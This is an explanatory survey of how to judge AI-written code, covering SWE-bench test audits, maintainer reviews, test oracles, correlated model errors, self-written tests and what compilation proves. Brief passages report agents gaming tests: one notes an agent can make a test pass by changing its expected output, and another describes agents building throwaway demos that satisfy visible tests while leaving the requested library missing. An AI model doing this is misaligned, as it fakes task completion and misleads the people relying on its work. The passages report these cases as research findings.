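Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, had the language model GPT-4o write additional tests and took the expected results from the reference patch. When an agent's patch and the reference patch gave different results, two of the researchers judged whether the original tests were too weak. The team found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests. Of the 584 patches that had passed the original tests for those tasks, 92 were wrong.

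One task was to make Seaborn, a plotting library, fit a curve to data with missing values. The original test used data in which both x and y had missing values. An agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two lists had different lengths. The patch passed the original test but failed when only x had a missing value.

Yu and colleagues also found mistakes in the software that reads the test results. The grader extracts each test's name and outcome from a text log, and it sometimes mistook a line of description, such as "Regression for #9362", for a test name. Such mistakes affected the records of 271 of the 500 tasks. With this software corrected, 79 patches that the grader had recorded as passing turned out to have failed. Better tests would not have prevented these false acceptances, because the errors arose after the tests had run. In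 total, the audit found 345 wrongly accepted patches across SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task version that shares some tasks with Verified.

In March 2026 the same lead author published *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which used a much harsher set of tests. A language model first wrote tests for code near the patch that no test had executed. In a form of mutation testing, it then wrote incorrect variants of the reference patch that passed the existing tests, and wrote further tests to reject them. These variants imitated the plausible mistakes of a programmer who had misunderstood part of the task, rather than making the small edits usual in mutation testing.

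The thirty leading agents on SWE-bench Verified had produced 11,041 passing patches by the end of 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent dropped to fifth place.

Some of the new tests were faulty. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 in which the added tests required incidental details of the reference patch. They corrected those tests before counting. Without those 53 tasks, the strengthened tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2%. The UTBoost tests reject only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, about 1%. The measured error rate for the same set of patches therefore ranges from 1% to 20%, depending on who wrote the additional tests.

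The highest of these figures probably includes some patches that are not clearly wrong. In one Django task, the developer's fix converts the database password to text before passing it to another program. Patches from 25 agents leave out the conversion and fail a new test that uses a numeric password. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong, but the issue, as they summarise it, concerns how Django passes the password along and doesn't mention numeric passwords. They also classified 100 rejected patches by hand and found 47 logic errors and 35 incomplete fixes, but they list no category for valid alternative fixes.

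Extra tests still cover only some inputs. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark discussed in a later section, instead calls for machine-checked proofs that cover every input its specifications allow.

### Correct patches that fail

A failed test is also weak evidence that code is wrong. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, explain why correct patches that fail are harder to detect than wrong patches that pass. A single wrong patch that passes shows that a test is weak, but a patch that fails may be either wrong or correct. To find out which, someone has to compare it with an issue written in ordinary English.

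*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each one, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in at least 82 of the tasks (59.4%). OpenAI chose the tasks on which unfair tests were most likely to turn up, so that percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks were flawless, the 82 would make up 16% of SWE-bench Verified.

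In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they enforced details of one implementation. For example, the tests for a task from Pylint, a Python code analyser, import a function named `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the issue, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test of its behaviour runs. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked for things that the task description left out. One SymPy pull request fixed three issues. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

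An agent can pass unfair tests if the answer was in its model's training data. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's staff had identified as almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task does not explicitly mention, and the model's written reasoning included a note that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. A pass on such a task may show that the patch works, but it is poor evidence that the model could solve an unfamiliar problem.

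OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final judgement. In a separate review, five engineers examined each task. The agent-assisted review classed 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers' review classed 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

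"Broken" covers tasks that reject correct code as well as tasks that accept wrong code. The engineers judged that tests checking too little were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the AI-assisted review estimated 4.1%. Contracted engineers reviewed and corrected tasks for a repaired version, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which appeared in October 2026.

OpenAI's audits counted flawed tasks, while Aggarwal and Hu tried to find out how many good patches such tasks reject. They had two language models read the issue and tests for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In 117 tasks, both models classified the tests as requiring more than the issue did. One of these tasks concerns a Django form that crashed when a user submitted a date with an enormous year. Stopping the crash would resolve the issue, but the test passes only if the program returns exactly the text "0-0-0".

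One of the models then loosened the tests wherever the issue didn't specify a detail. The loosened tests still had to fail on the old code and pass with the reference patch. Aggarwal and Hu reran 2,186 patches that the thirty leading agents had written for flagged tasks and that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests. With the loosened tests, 61% passed.

Loosening any test lets more patches through, including wrong ones. As a control, the researchers had the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. Inspecting a few of these suggested that most still missed a case that the original test rightly covered. So the 61% is an upper limit on the share of correct patches. If all of those patches were correct, each of the thirty agents would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or 7 to 12 percentage points.

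SWE-ABS lowers the average score of its thirty agents by 14.6 points, so the two corrections would partly cancel in a ranking of agents. But they concern different patches, so a benchmark score can be nearly right while many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. This cancellation doesn't help a developer decide whether to install a particular patch.

### What maintainers would merge

A project may not want a patch even if it behaves correctly. In a study published in March 2026, four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each patch or request changes, without being told whether a person or an AI had written it.

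The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree, or apply different standards now. The researchers treated 68% as the best score a patch-writer could expect and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scored 50%.

The division assumes that maintainers never accept a patch they should turn down. Let m be the true share of mergeable patches, and suppose that maintainers accept a mergeable patch with probability 0.68 and an unmergeable one with probability a. Then

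acceptance rate = 0.68m + a(1 − m).

With a = 0, an acceptance rate of 34% gives m = 50%. With a = 0.1, it gives only 41%.

After the adjustment, the models' merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below their SWE-bench scores, compared with 35 points without it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

Only some of the rejected patches behaved wrongly, judging by the main reason the maintainers gave for each rejection. These patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code. Others were too long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, which makes code harder to maintain but doesn't change what it does. The reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to solve the problem. The improvement from Claude 4 Opus to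 Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in the quality of the code.

One half is a poor estimate of the error rate for other reasons too. The agents in the study had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. The maintainers had to judge the patches without their projects' automatic checks, so they may have missed some bugs.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected patch on only one of 27 tasks. That rate is far lower than the one Aggarwal and Hu suggest, but their 61% applies only to tasks already flagged as unfair, and the 31 patches were not a random sample.

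Rejections in everyday development are even harder to interpret. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) analyses 717 pull requests from AI agents. Only 35.7% of the rejections were clear failures by the agent, while 31.2% were related to the project's workflow and 33.1% had no recorded reason.

### Did the 51 undecided patches have a right answer?

Wang and colleagues could not classify 51 of their 77 patches because the issue and the project's code did not show what the program should do. One of these patches was for Matplotlib, another plotting library. Saving a figure to a file crashed because Python could not save the figure's "canvas", the component that displays it on screen. The AI's patch leaves the canvas out of the file, so a loaded figure has none, while the developer's patch keeps the canvas accessible after loading. Both patches stop the crash, which was the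 only fix requested in the issue.

The maintainers may always have expected a loaded figure to have a canvas but never written this down. If so, the patch was wrong from the start, and an auditor could have found out by asking them. Wang and colleagues relied on the written record, so some of their 51 cases may be of this kind. Alternatively, the maintainers may have been happy with either behaviour. Then the specification allows both, just as a sort by age allows people of the same age to appear in any order, and the patch is correct.

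Another possibility is that nobody had thought about the question, although some users would care about the answer. Then there was no intent for an auditor to discover. A maintainer who now decides that loaded figures need a canvas is adding to the specification, and the patch becomes wrong only under the new version. Even the perfect oracle G could not return an answer until somebody made that decision. To the extent that the 51 patches are like this, the error rate of the 877 has no exact value, and the range from 11% to 31% partly reflects decisions that nobody has made.

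Consulting more experts does not always help. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judgements on each. All five judgements agreed for only 118 patches. These developers did not maintain the projects, so they too had to infer what the maintainers wanted.

Tests can also be too strict because the issue omits a detail. The Django issue did not specify what to return for an impossible date, but the developer who fixed the problem happened to write a test for it, so SWE-bench fails any patch that returns something other than "0-0-0". The Matplotlib issue did not specify whether a loaded figure needs a canvas, and no test in the benchmark covered this, so the patch passed.

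## Who decides what the right output is, and can the same AI decide it?

Some programs compute answers that nobody has yet, such as digits of π beyond the current record, so there is no stored answer to check their output against. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker called a program "non-testable" if no oracle exists for it, or if working out the right output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice. Course slides from COINSE, a software engineering research group, list three types: programs that answer an unsolved question, programs with too much output to check, and programs that the tester misunderstands. In the third case, the tester still gives verdicts, but some of them are wrong. The same happens when an AI misreads a request and then writes both the program and its tests.

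Barr and colleagues, in their 2015 survey, sort oracles by where the judgement comes from:

- A *specified* oracle applies a formal specification, such as the two sorting conditions.
- A *derived* oracle uses other information, such as documentation, an earlier version of the program or the output of a second program.
- An *implicit* oracle looks for behaviour that is wrong in almost any program, such as a crash.
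- A *human* oracle is a person who looks at the output and judges it.

An implicit oracle takes the least effort because it requires no knowledge of the task. Without that knowledge, it accepts the sorting function that loses repeats, because that function never crashes.

### Which part is wrong when a test fails?

A test result depends on the program, the input and the oracle together. In *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011) show why researchers can't evaluate one of them in isolation. Their example is a program that should output, at each step, the input from the previous step, but mistakenly doubles each input before storing it. The inputs are whole numbers from −49 to 50. One test suite contains all 100 possible one-step tests, and another contains a single random two-step test.

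Which test suite is better depends on what the oracle checks. If it checks only the program's output, the 100 one-step tests never find the bug, because the doubled number has not reached the output yet. The single two-step test finds it 99% of the time, missing it only when the first input is zero. If the oracle also checks the stored number, the one-step tests always find the bug, while the two-step test finds it 99.99% of the time.

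The oracle can also be at fault. Staats and colleagues mention one that expects exactly 1⅓ and rejects 1.3334, although the application doesn't need more precision. The four possible combinations for a sorting test on [2, 1, 2] show how little a verdict reveals by itself:

| Program returns | Expected output in the test | Verdict | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 2] | [1, 2, 2] | Pass | Nothing |
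| [1, 2] | [1, 2, 2] | Fail | The program |
| [1, 2, 2] | [1, 2] | Fail | The oracle |
| [1, 2] | [1, 2] | Pass | Both |

Philosophers of science call a similar difficulty the Duhem–Quine problem. A scientist derives a prediction from a theory together with assumptions about instruments and background conditions, so a failed prediction shows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws, assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed, they looked for another planet that turned out not to exist. Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the orbit.

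Testers can usually find the source of a failure more easily than astronomers can, because testers can replace one part at a time. They can run the same test on a trusted program, or judge the same output with a second oracle. They can also ask the people responsible for the program what it should do, and if that is still undecided, those people can decide it. An AI agent with permission to edit both the program and the tests also has to choose which to treat as wrong, and it can always make a test pass by changing the expected output.

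### Two ways to test without a stored answer

*Metamorphic testing* runs a program on related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. For example, sin x equals sin(π − x) for every x. Suppose a program approximates the sine by x − x³/6 + x⁵/120, the first three terms of a standard series. It returns 0.8417 for x = 1 and 0.8800 for π − 1. The two results should be equal, so even a tester who doesn't know the sine of 1 can tell that at least one is wrong. The comparison needs a small tolerance, because computers store π only approximately.

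A program can satisfy such a relation and still be wrong. A program that returns −sin x instead of sin x passes this test for every x. It also passes a second test, that sin²x + sin²(π/2 − x) equals 1, because squaring removes the sign.

For sorting, one useful relation is that joining a list to a copy of itself should double the length of the output. The faulty function fails this test because it returns [1, 2, 3] for both [3, 1, 2] and [3, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2], even though the original list has no repeats. The tester still has to choose relations that hold. Shuffling a list of numbers should not change the sorted result, but shuffling a list of people may change the result of a correct sort by age if two of them are the same age.

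*Differential testing* runs two implementations on the same input and compares their outputs. If the outputs differ and only one output is acceptable, at least one implementation is wrong. Wang and colleagues used this method to compare AI-written patches with developers' patches, and often could not tell which behaviour was right. If the outputs match, both implementations may be right, or both may contain the same error.

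### What a second check adds

Suppose each of two checks misses 10% of wrong programs. If their misses are independent, the second check misses 10% of the wrong programs that got past the first, so together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. But if the second check misses 60% of those programs, together they miss 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%.

Suppose that out of 1,000 wrong programs, 100 pass the first check and 60 of those also pass the second. If the second check misses only 40 of the other 900, its overall miss rate is also 10%. Measuring each check separately would therefore not reveal that they tend to miss the same programs.

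The difference matters most when the AI is usually wrong. If one program in ten is correct, then by the earlier Bayes formula a program that passes two independent checks has a 92% chance of being correct, but one that passes the two correlated checks has only a 65% chance.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers have long hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams implement the same specification, and the system takes the majority answer. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes early uses with two programs. The Airbus A310's slat and flap controls disconnected if the outputs of their two programs differed too much, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red if its two programs disagreed. Some engineers also proposed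 testing two programs by comparing their outputs on huge numbers of inputs, without working out the right outputs. In all these uses, an identical mistake in both programs goes unnoticed.

Knight and Leveson's experiment, published in 1986, tested the assumption directly. Students at two American universities wrote 27 Pascal programs from one specification, with instructions not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out common faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and, for each input, compared each program's 241 yes/no results with those of a separate, heavily tested "gold" program.

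Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But several programs failed together on far more inputs than would be expected if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. In questionnaires, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest.

Most of the programmers had little work experience, so the result does not show how often professional teams would share mistakes. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers them. The experiment may also have underestimated the correlation, because it would have missed any mistake that the gold program shared with all 27 others. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*,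 add that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, language model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those made no errors on a million further inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

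Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from different companies' models.

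Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a majority vote among three failed on 131. One very bad program accounts for more than half of all the individual failures, and voting almost removes its effect. Most of the remaining failures come from the shared mistake. If 18 of the 48 programs made it, about 31% of the possible groups of three would contain at least two of them and fail on the same 419 or so inputs, which alone would give an average of 131.

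A few of the other failures are partly due to the oracle. The specification leaves open which of two methods a program should use to compare an angle with a limit. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but can give different answers under the tolerance that the specification prescribes. Ron and colleagues count a program as wrong if it uses a different method from their reference program.

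*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers more tasks, with twelve models and 224 contest problems. If two programs fail independently, and one fails 6 of 30 tests while the other fails 5, they should share 6 × 5 / 30 = 1 failure on average. About 66% of program pairs shared significantly more failures than that formula predicts, and about 72% did on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. Hard tests can produce some of this overlap even when the programs share no misunderstanding, so the researchers also read about 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault.

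Taking a majority vote among five programs raised the average share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91. That was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Changing the prompt made little difference. No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98. The study left out the largest models of its time, so newer ones may behave differently.

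Evidence conflicts on whether better models share fewer mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which mainly uses question-answering benchmarks, found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. On one benchmark, two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both missed. The two studies measure different things, since models can fail on different questions and still give matching answers when they fail together.

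### Tests written by the AI that wrote the code

A model can write tests by reading its own program. Suppose it writes the faulty sorting function, runs it on [2, 1, 2] and stores the result, [1, 2], as the expected output. The test passes, as in the last row of the table above. The test can help programmers notice later changes in behaviour, but it will fail when someone fixes the bug.

Programmers who practise test-driven development write a test and watch it fail before they write the code. With existing code, they can break the program on purpose and see whether the test fails. Both methods expose tests that can never fail, but neither shows that an expected output is right. For example, the test above fails if a programmer makes the sorting function return its input unchanged, even though the test's expected output is wrong.

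*Knowledge as Code* (Monperrus, 2026) used eight months of one researcher's sessions with coding agents to trace where the agents get the contents of their tests. Of 2,999 edits to test files, 19% contained a value or name that first appeared in the output of a program the agent ran. Another 33% drew on existing files, and 48% on what Monperrus classes as prior knowledge, which includes training data and some material the agent read during the session. An observed value is good evidence if it came from an outside service that the program has to work with, but if it came from the program under test, it only records what that program did. The study does not separate these two cases.

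Coding agents also make heavy use of mocks, according to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026). A mock is a stand-in for a real component, such as a fake payment service that always replies "accepted". Mocks make tests fast and easy to write, but they behave the way the test's author assumes the real component does. If the AI misunderstands the payment service in the same way when it writes both the program and the mock, the test passes but the real payment fails.

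But for many projects, the realistic alternative to AI-written tests is no tests. *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (Hora, Montandon and Petrillo, 2026) examined 335 projects whose developers called them "vibe-coded", meaning that they had asked an AI for the code, often without fully understanding the result. Only 52.8% had any tests, compared with about 90% of popular GitHub projects, though the share of vibe-coded projects with tests reached 72.2% in late 2026.

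Self-testing has other advantages. Many bugs are slips, and a model that omitted a case while writing the code may include it while writing a test. Checking an answer can also be simpler than computing it. For example, a few lines of code can check that a sorting function's output contains the same items as its input. And the result of running the program doesn't depend on the model's assessment of the code. Even the second check in the earlier example, which missed 60% of the errors the first had missed, reduced the share of undetected errors from 10% to 6%.

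*VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well twelve models find bugs in nearly correct AI-written programs. The researchers told each model that a program contained a bug and asked for a test that would expose it. On average, 86% of the tests had valid inputs, but only 61% had the right expected output and made the faulty program fail. The best model reached 80% and the worst 26%. When the models first had to decide whether there was a bug, the average fell to 50%.

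The main difficulty was choosing the input. When a model found an input that exposed the bug, it usually gave the right expected output too. So a model can often serve as the oracle on clearly specified contest problems. The faulty programs came from several models, so the experiment does not isolate how well a model tests its own work.

In the same study, having a model write a test before repairing the program lowered its first-attempt success rate from 58.6% to 51.8% on average, because tests that missed the bug led to worse repairs. When both kinds of test exposed the bug, strong models made better repairs with a test they had just written than with an "external" one. Salesforce's own paper, *VIBEPASS*, reports a gain of 16.9 percentage points for GPT-5.2 Codex but a loss of 28.1 points for the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The same model had generated the "external" tests in an earlier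 step, so the comparison provides little evidence about tests from an independent author.

Independently written tests also have limits. *Building to the Test* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents had to build a software library. They left the library incomplete when they didn't have the tests, but when the tests were available as they worked, they put the tested behaviour into a throwaway demo and left the library itself unused or missing.

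### Estimating error from disagreement

A model can also write several programs for the same task, so that a tester can compare their outputs. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, show what such a comparison proves. Let E be the probability that a program sampled from the model gives a wrong output on a randomly chosen input. Let I, the *incoherence*, be the probability that two independently sampled programs give different outputs on such an input. If only one output is right, two different outputs cannot both be right. The probability that at least one program is wrong is at most E + E, so

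I ≤ 2E.

If the programs disagree on 20% of inputs, the model's error rate on the task is at least 10%, and the tester can work this out without any stored answers.

The inequality gives no upper limit on the error E. If every sampled sorting function drops duplicate values, the functions agree with each other, so the disagreement rate I is zero however often they are wrong. By the rule of three, about 300 random comparisons without a disagreement would show with 95% confidence that I is below 1%, but E could still be anything up to 100%.

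Valentin and colleagues tried the method with 16 models on two benchmarks of short Python tasks, sampling ten programs per task and running them on 1,000 generated inputs. Disagreement revealed 69% of the tasks with errors on one benchmark and 66% on the other. On tasks where the programs never disagreed, the average error rate was 19% on the first benchmark and 5% on the second, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks. Some of these errors may come from the benchmarks themselves, where the researchers acknowledge that a task description may be ambiguous or a reference program wrong. For GPT-4o, sampling 50 programs instead of ten raised the detection rate from 72% to 81% on the first benchmark.

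The method produces no false alarms as long as each input has a single right output. Lahiri's request to remove duplicates from a list doesn't meet that condition because it has two valid readings. If half of the sampled programs follow each reading, the two halves will disagree even though each program is correct on its own reading. The disagreement is still useful because it gives the developer an example to show the person who made the request. If the model always chooses the same reading, its programs will agree with each other and with any tests or formal specification it writes on that reading. The person who made the request may then not discover the misunderstanding until they see an output.

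## What does it show that a program compiles?

An AI that misreads a request can repeat the mistake in the tests it writes, but it doesn't write the compiler. Because the compiler works only from the code, the AI's misreading can't bias the result, but the result can't reveal the misreading either.

A compiler checks code in roughly three stages:

- *Syntax*: the text has to follow the language's grammar. A missing bracket is an error at this stage.
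- *Names*: every name has to refer to something that the program or one of its libraries defines. AI models sometimes call library functions that do not exist, and this stage catches them.
- *Types*: every operation has to receive the kind of data it works on, so a function that sorts integers cannot take a word.

Languages differ in how much they check before a program runs. Python checks little more than syntax, so a call to a missing function fails only when execution reaches it. Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors, checks all three, but its compiler still accepts the earlier function that returns its input unchanged:

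`fn sort(list: Vec<i32>) -> Vec<i32> { list }`

The part before the braces gives the function's type, which requires only that it take a list of 32-bit integers and return another.

### What "cannot go wrong" covers

Type checking can still establish something that a few tests cannot, because its guarantee covers every run of the program. Milner (1978), in *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming*, proved for a small language that well-typed programs cannot "go wrong". In Milner's definition, a special value called *wrong* represents a failure while the program runs. Only two things produce it: an "if" whose condition is neither true nor false, and an attempt to use something that isn't a function as a function. The theorem is roughly this:

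If the typing rules give an expression e the type τ, and every predefined name in e has a value of its declared type, then the value of e has type τ.

Since *wrong* has no type, e cannot evaluate to it. The proof works up from the parts of an expression to the whole. For example, if f turns integers into lists and x is an integer, then f(x) is a list. The theorem permits endless loops, because Milner counts a computation that never finishes as having every type. A sorting function that does nothing but call itself forever is therefore well typed.

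*A Logical Approach to Type Soundness* (Timany, Krebbers and colleagues, 2024) describes the version of type soundness that most researchers now prove. A program is "stuck" if it has not finished but the language defines no next step. *Preservation* means that a well-typed program stays well typed after each step, and *progress* means that a well-typed program has either finished or can take another step. Together they imply that a well-typed program never gets stuck.

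Language designers decide which errors successful compilation rules out. Robert Harper's textbook chapter *Type Safety* points out that under the obvious typing rule, 3 divided by 0 is well typed but stuck, meaning that the language's rules define no next step. The designers can make the types strict enough to rule out a zero divisor, or define division by zero to produce an error message. Most choose the error message, because the stricter types would reject too many useful programs. A program that stops with that message then counts as well behaved, even if its users needed an answer.

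### Moving requirements into types

More precise types exclude more wrong programs. In Rust, every value has one owner, and other code can borrow it. The compiler allows either several borrowers that only read the value or a single one that can change it. If a sorting function borrows a list to change it, no other part of the program can read or edit the list until the function finishes. In the earlier example of customer names, this exclusive access was an assumption in the environment model M. Rust's compiler enforces it within one program but can't stop a second program from editing the same database.

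Rust also has blocks marked `unsafe`, which permit operations that the compiler cannot check, such as reading from a list without first confirming that the position exists. The usual soundness theorem doesn't cover programs with such blocks. Timany and colleagues therefore define types by how code behaves, so a programmer can prove that a library with unsafe code still respects its type. Researchers have used this approach in a machine-checked soundness proof for a large subset of Rust.

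*Dependent types* can rule out more errors because they can include values, such as the length of a list. The table shows which faulty sorting functions would still compile under each of three types.

| Type of the sorting function | Always returns an empty list | Drops repeats | Returns its input |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of integers → list of integers | Compiles | Compiles | Compiles |
| List of n integers → list of n integers | Rejected | Rejected | Compiles |
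| List x → list y, with proofs of sorted(y) and perm(y, x) | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

In the last row, the type contains the whole specification of sorting. The programmer has to supply the proofs, and the type checker checks them. Languages that check proofs this way normally require functions to terminate. Otherwise a function that loops forever could have any type, including the type of a proof that an unsorted list is sorted.

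### Who decides whether a program is legal?

With ordinary types, successful compilation comes close to settling whether a text is a legal program, because that is largely a matter of convention. It is only evidence about whether the program does its job, which is a matter of fact.

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a creator of Unix, gives an example of the convention changing. He wanted to add `\v`, for a vertical tab, to the C language. Unix programmers wrote their C compiler in C, so the natural change was to use `\v` in the compiler's own source code. The existing compiler rejected this, and in Thompson's words the source was "not legal C". Programmers could get round this by writing the character's number, 11, instead and compiling that version. The new compiler then accepted the text that the old one had rejected.

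C also has a published standard, and a compiler can violate it. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, found that one version of GCC, a widely used C compiler, translated a comparison so that 1 came out greater than 255. Programmers call that a bug in GCC. But compilers can also shape the standard. The 1999 standard did not explicitly say that the remainder of the most negative integer divided by −1 is undefined. Most compilers treated it as undefined, and the 2011 standard made that explicit.

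The same program can behave differently under two compilers without either compiler being wrong. The 1999 C standard leaves 114 kinds of behaviour for each compiler to define, including how many bits an integer has. It leaves another 52 unspecified, such as the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments, and a compiler doesn't have to handle these the same way each time. The standard sets no requirements for a further 191 kinds, called *undefined behaviour*.

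Integer overflow is one of these. C's library sorting function needs a second function to compare two items, a and b, and puts a first if the result is negative. Programmers often write a comparison function that returns a − b. With a = 2,000,000,000 and b = −2,000,000,000, the difference is too large for a 32-bit integer. On many machines the result wraps round to −294,967,296, which puts the larger number first. The code compiles and passes tests on small numbers, but the C standard doesn't define its behaviour for these two.

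Compilers use this freedom to make programs faster. Yang and colleagues report that several compilers treated (x + 1) > x as always true, even though they computed the largest integer plus one as the smallest integer. In Google's Native Client, which ran untrusted code inside a protective sandbox, a routine rewrite of the code introduced an undefined shift operation. The compiler then turned a security check into an instruction that did nothing.

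### How often does compiled code work?

*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports how often AI-written programs for controlling industrial machinery compiled and how often they behaved correctly. The controllers repeatedly read their inputs, run the program and update their outputs. The researchers had eight AI models attempt 301 tasks with each of four code-generation methods, and compared every output with that of a hidden reference program. Of the 9,632 results, 83.99% compiled and 72.07% matched the reference on every output.

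One faulty program was supposed to shift four bits along by one place. Shifting a 0 into 1111 should give 0111. The program copied the 0 into the first position, then the first position into the second, and so on, which gave 0000. A correct program would fill the last position first and work backwards. Both versions use the same names and types, so both compile.

The difference grew with the length of the reference program. These figures are for code that the models wrote directly, without a repair step:

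| Lines in the reference program | Compiled | Matched the reference | Share of compiled programs that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 90.83% | 87.17% | 96% |
| 21–40 | 88.62% | 80.43% | 91% |
| 41–80 | 72.92% | 54.63% | 75% |
| Over 80 | 72.69% | 48.61% | 67% |

Across all 9,632 results, about 43% of the wrong programs compiled. With f at about 0.43 in the earlier Bayes formula, a successful compilation raises the probability that a program is correct from 72% to 86%. For the tests in SWE-bench Verified, f was roughly 0.13, although the tasks were very different. Chen and colleagues count small rounding differences as failures, so some of the "wrong" programs may be acceptable.

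A stricter language does not necessarily make compilation better evidence. *Perish or Flourish* (2026) reports that 24.28% of GPT-5's programs in Haskell, a language with a powerful type system, failed to compile, compared with 9.27% of its Scala programs. But of the programs that compiled, about 56% passed their tests in Haskell and 57% in Scala. GPT-5 may be worse at Haskell, which would hide any benefit from the stricter checks.

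Compiling is even weaker evidence of correctness when an AI can revise its code until it compiles. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026), access to a compiler raised the share of a small Qwen 3 model's programs that compiled by 79.4 percentage points, to 97.4%. Across the models tested, the number of correct solutions did not change significantly. When nearly every program compiles, whether right or wrong, compiling is almost no evidence that a program is correct.

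A failure to compile can mislead too. *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair* (2026) examined AI-written repairs to C functions and attributed only 18–19% of the compilation failures to malformed code from the model and about 64% to the evaluation setup, such as compiling a function without the rest of its project. Allowing longer answers cut the share of incomplete functions by 17 to 30 percentage points but raised the compilation rate by at most 1.3 points.

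### Bugs in the compiler

Even a correct program can fail if the compiler translates it wrongly. Yang and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, and ran each program through several compilers. Every program printed a number summarising its results, so if the number differed between compilers, at least one compiler had a bug. This differential testing works only if each program has a single meaning, so most of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding undefined and unspecified behaviour.

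In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. They never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output, whereas the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment often made the same mistakes. The team suggests that the compilers' errors differed because most of the bugs lie in their internal representations of programs, which vary widely.

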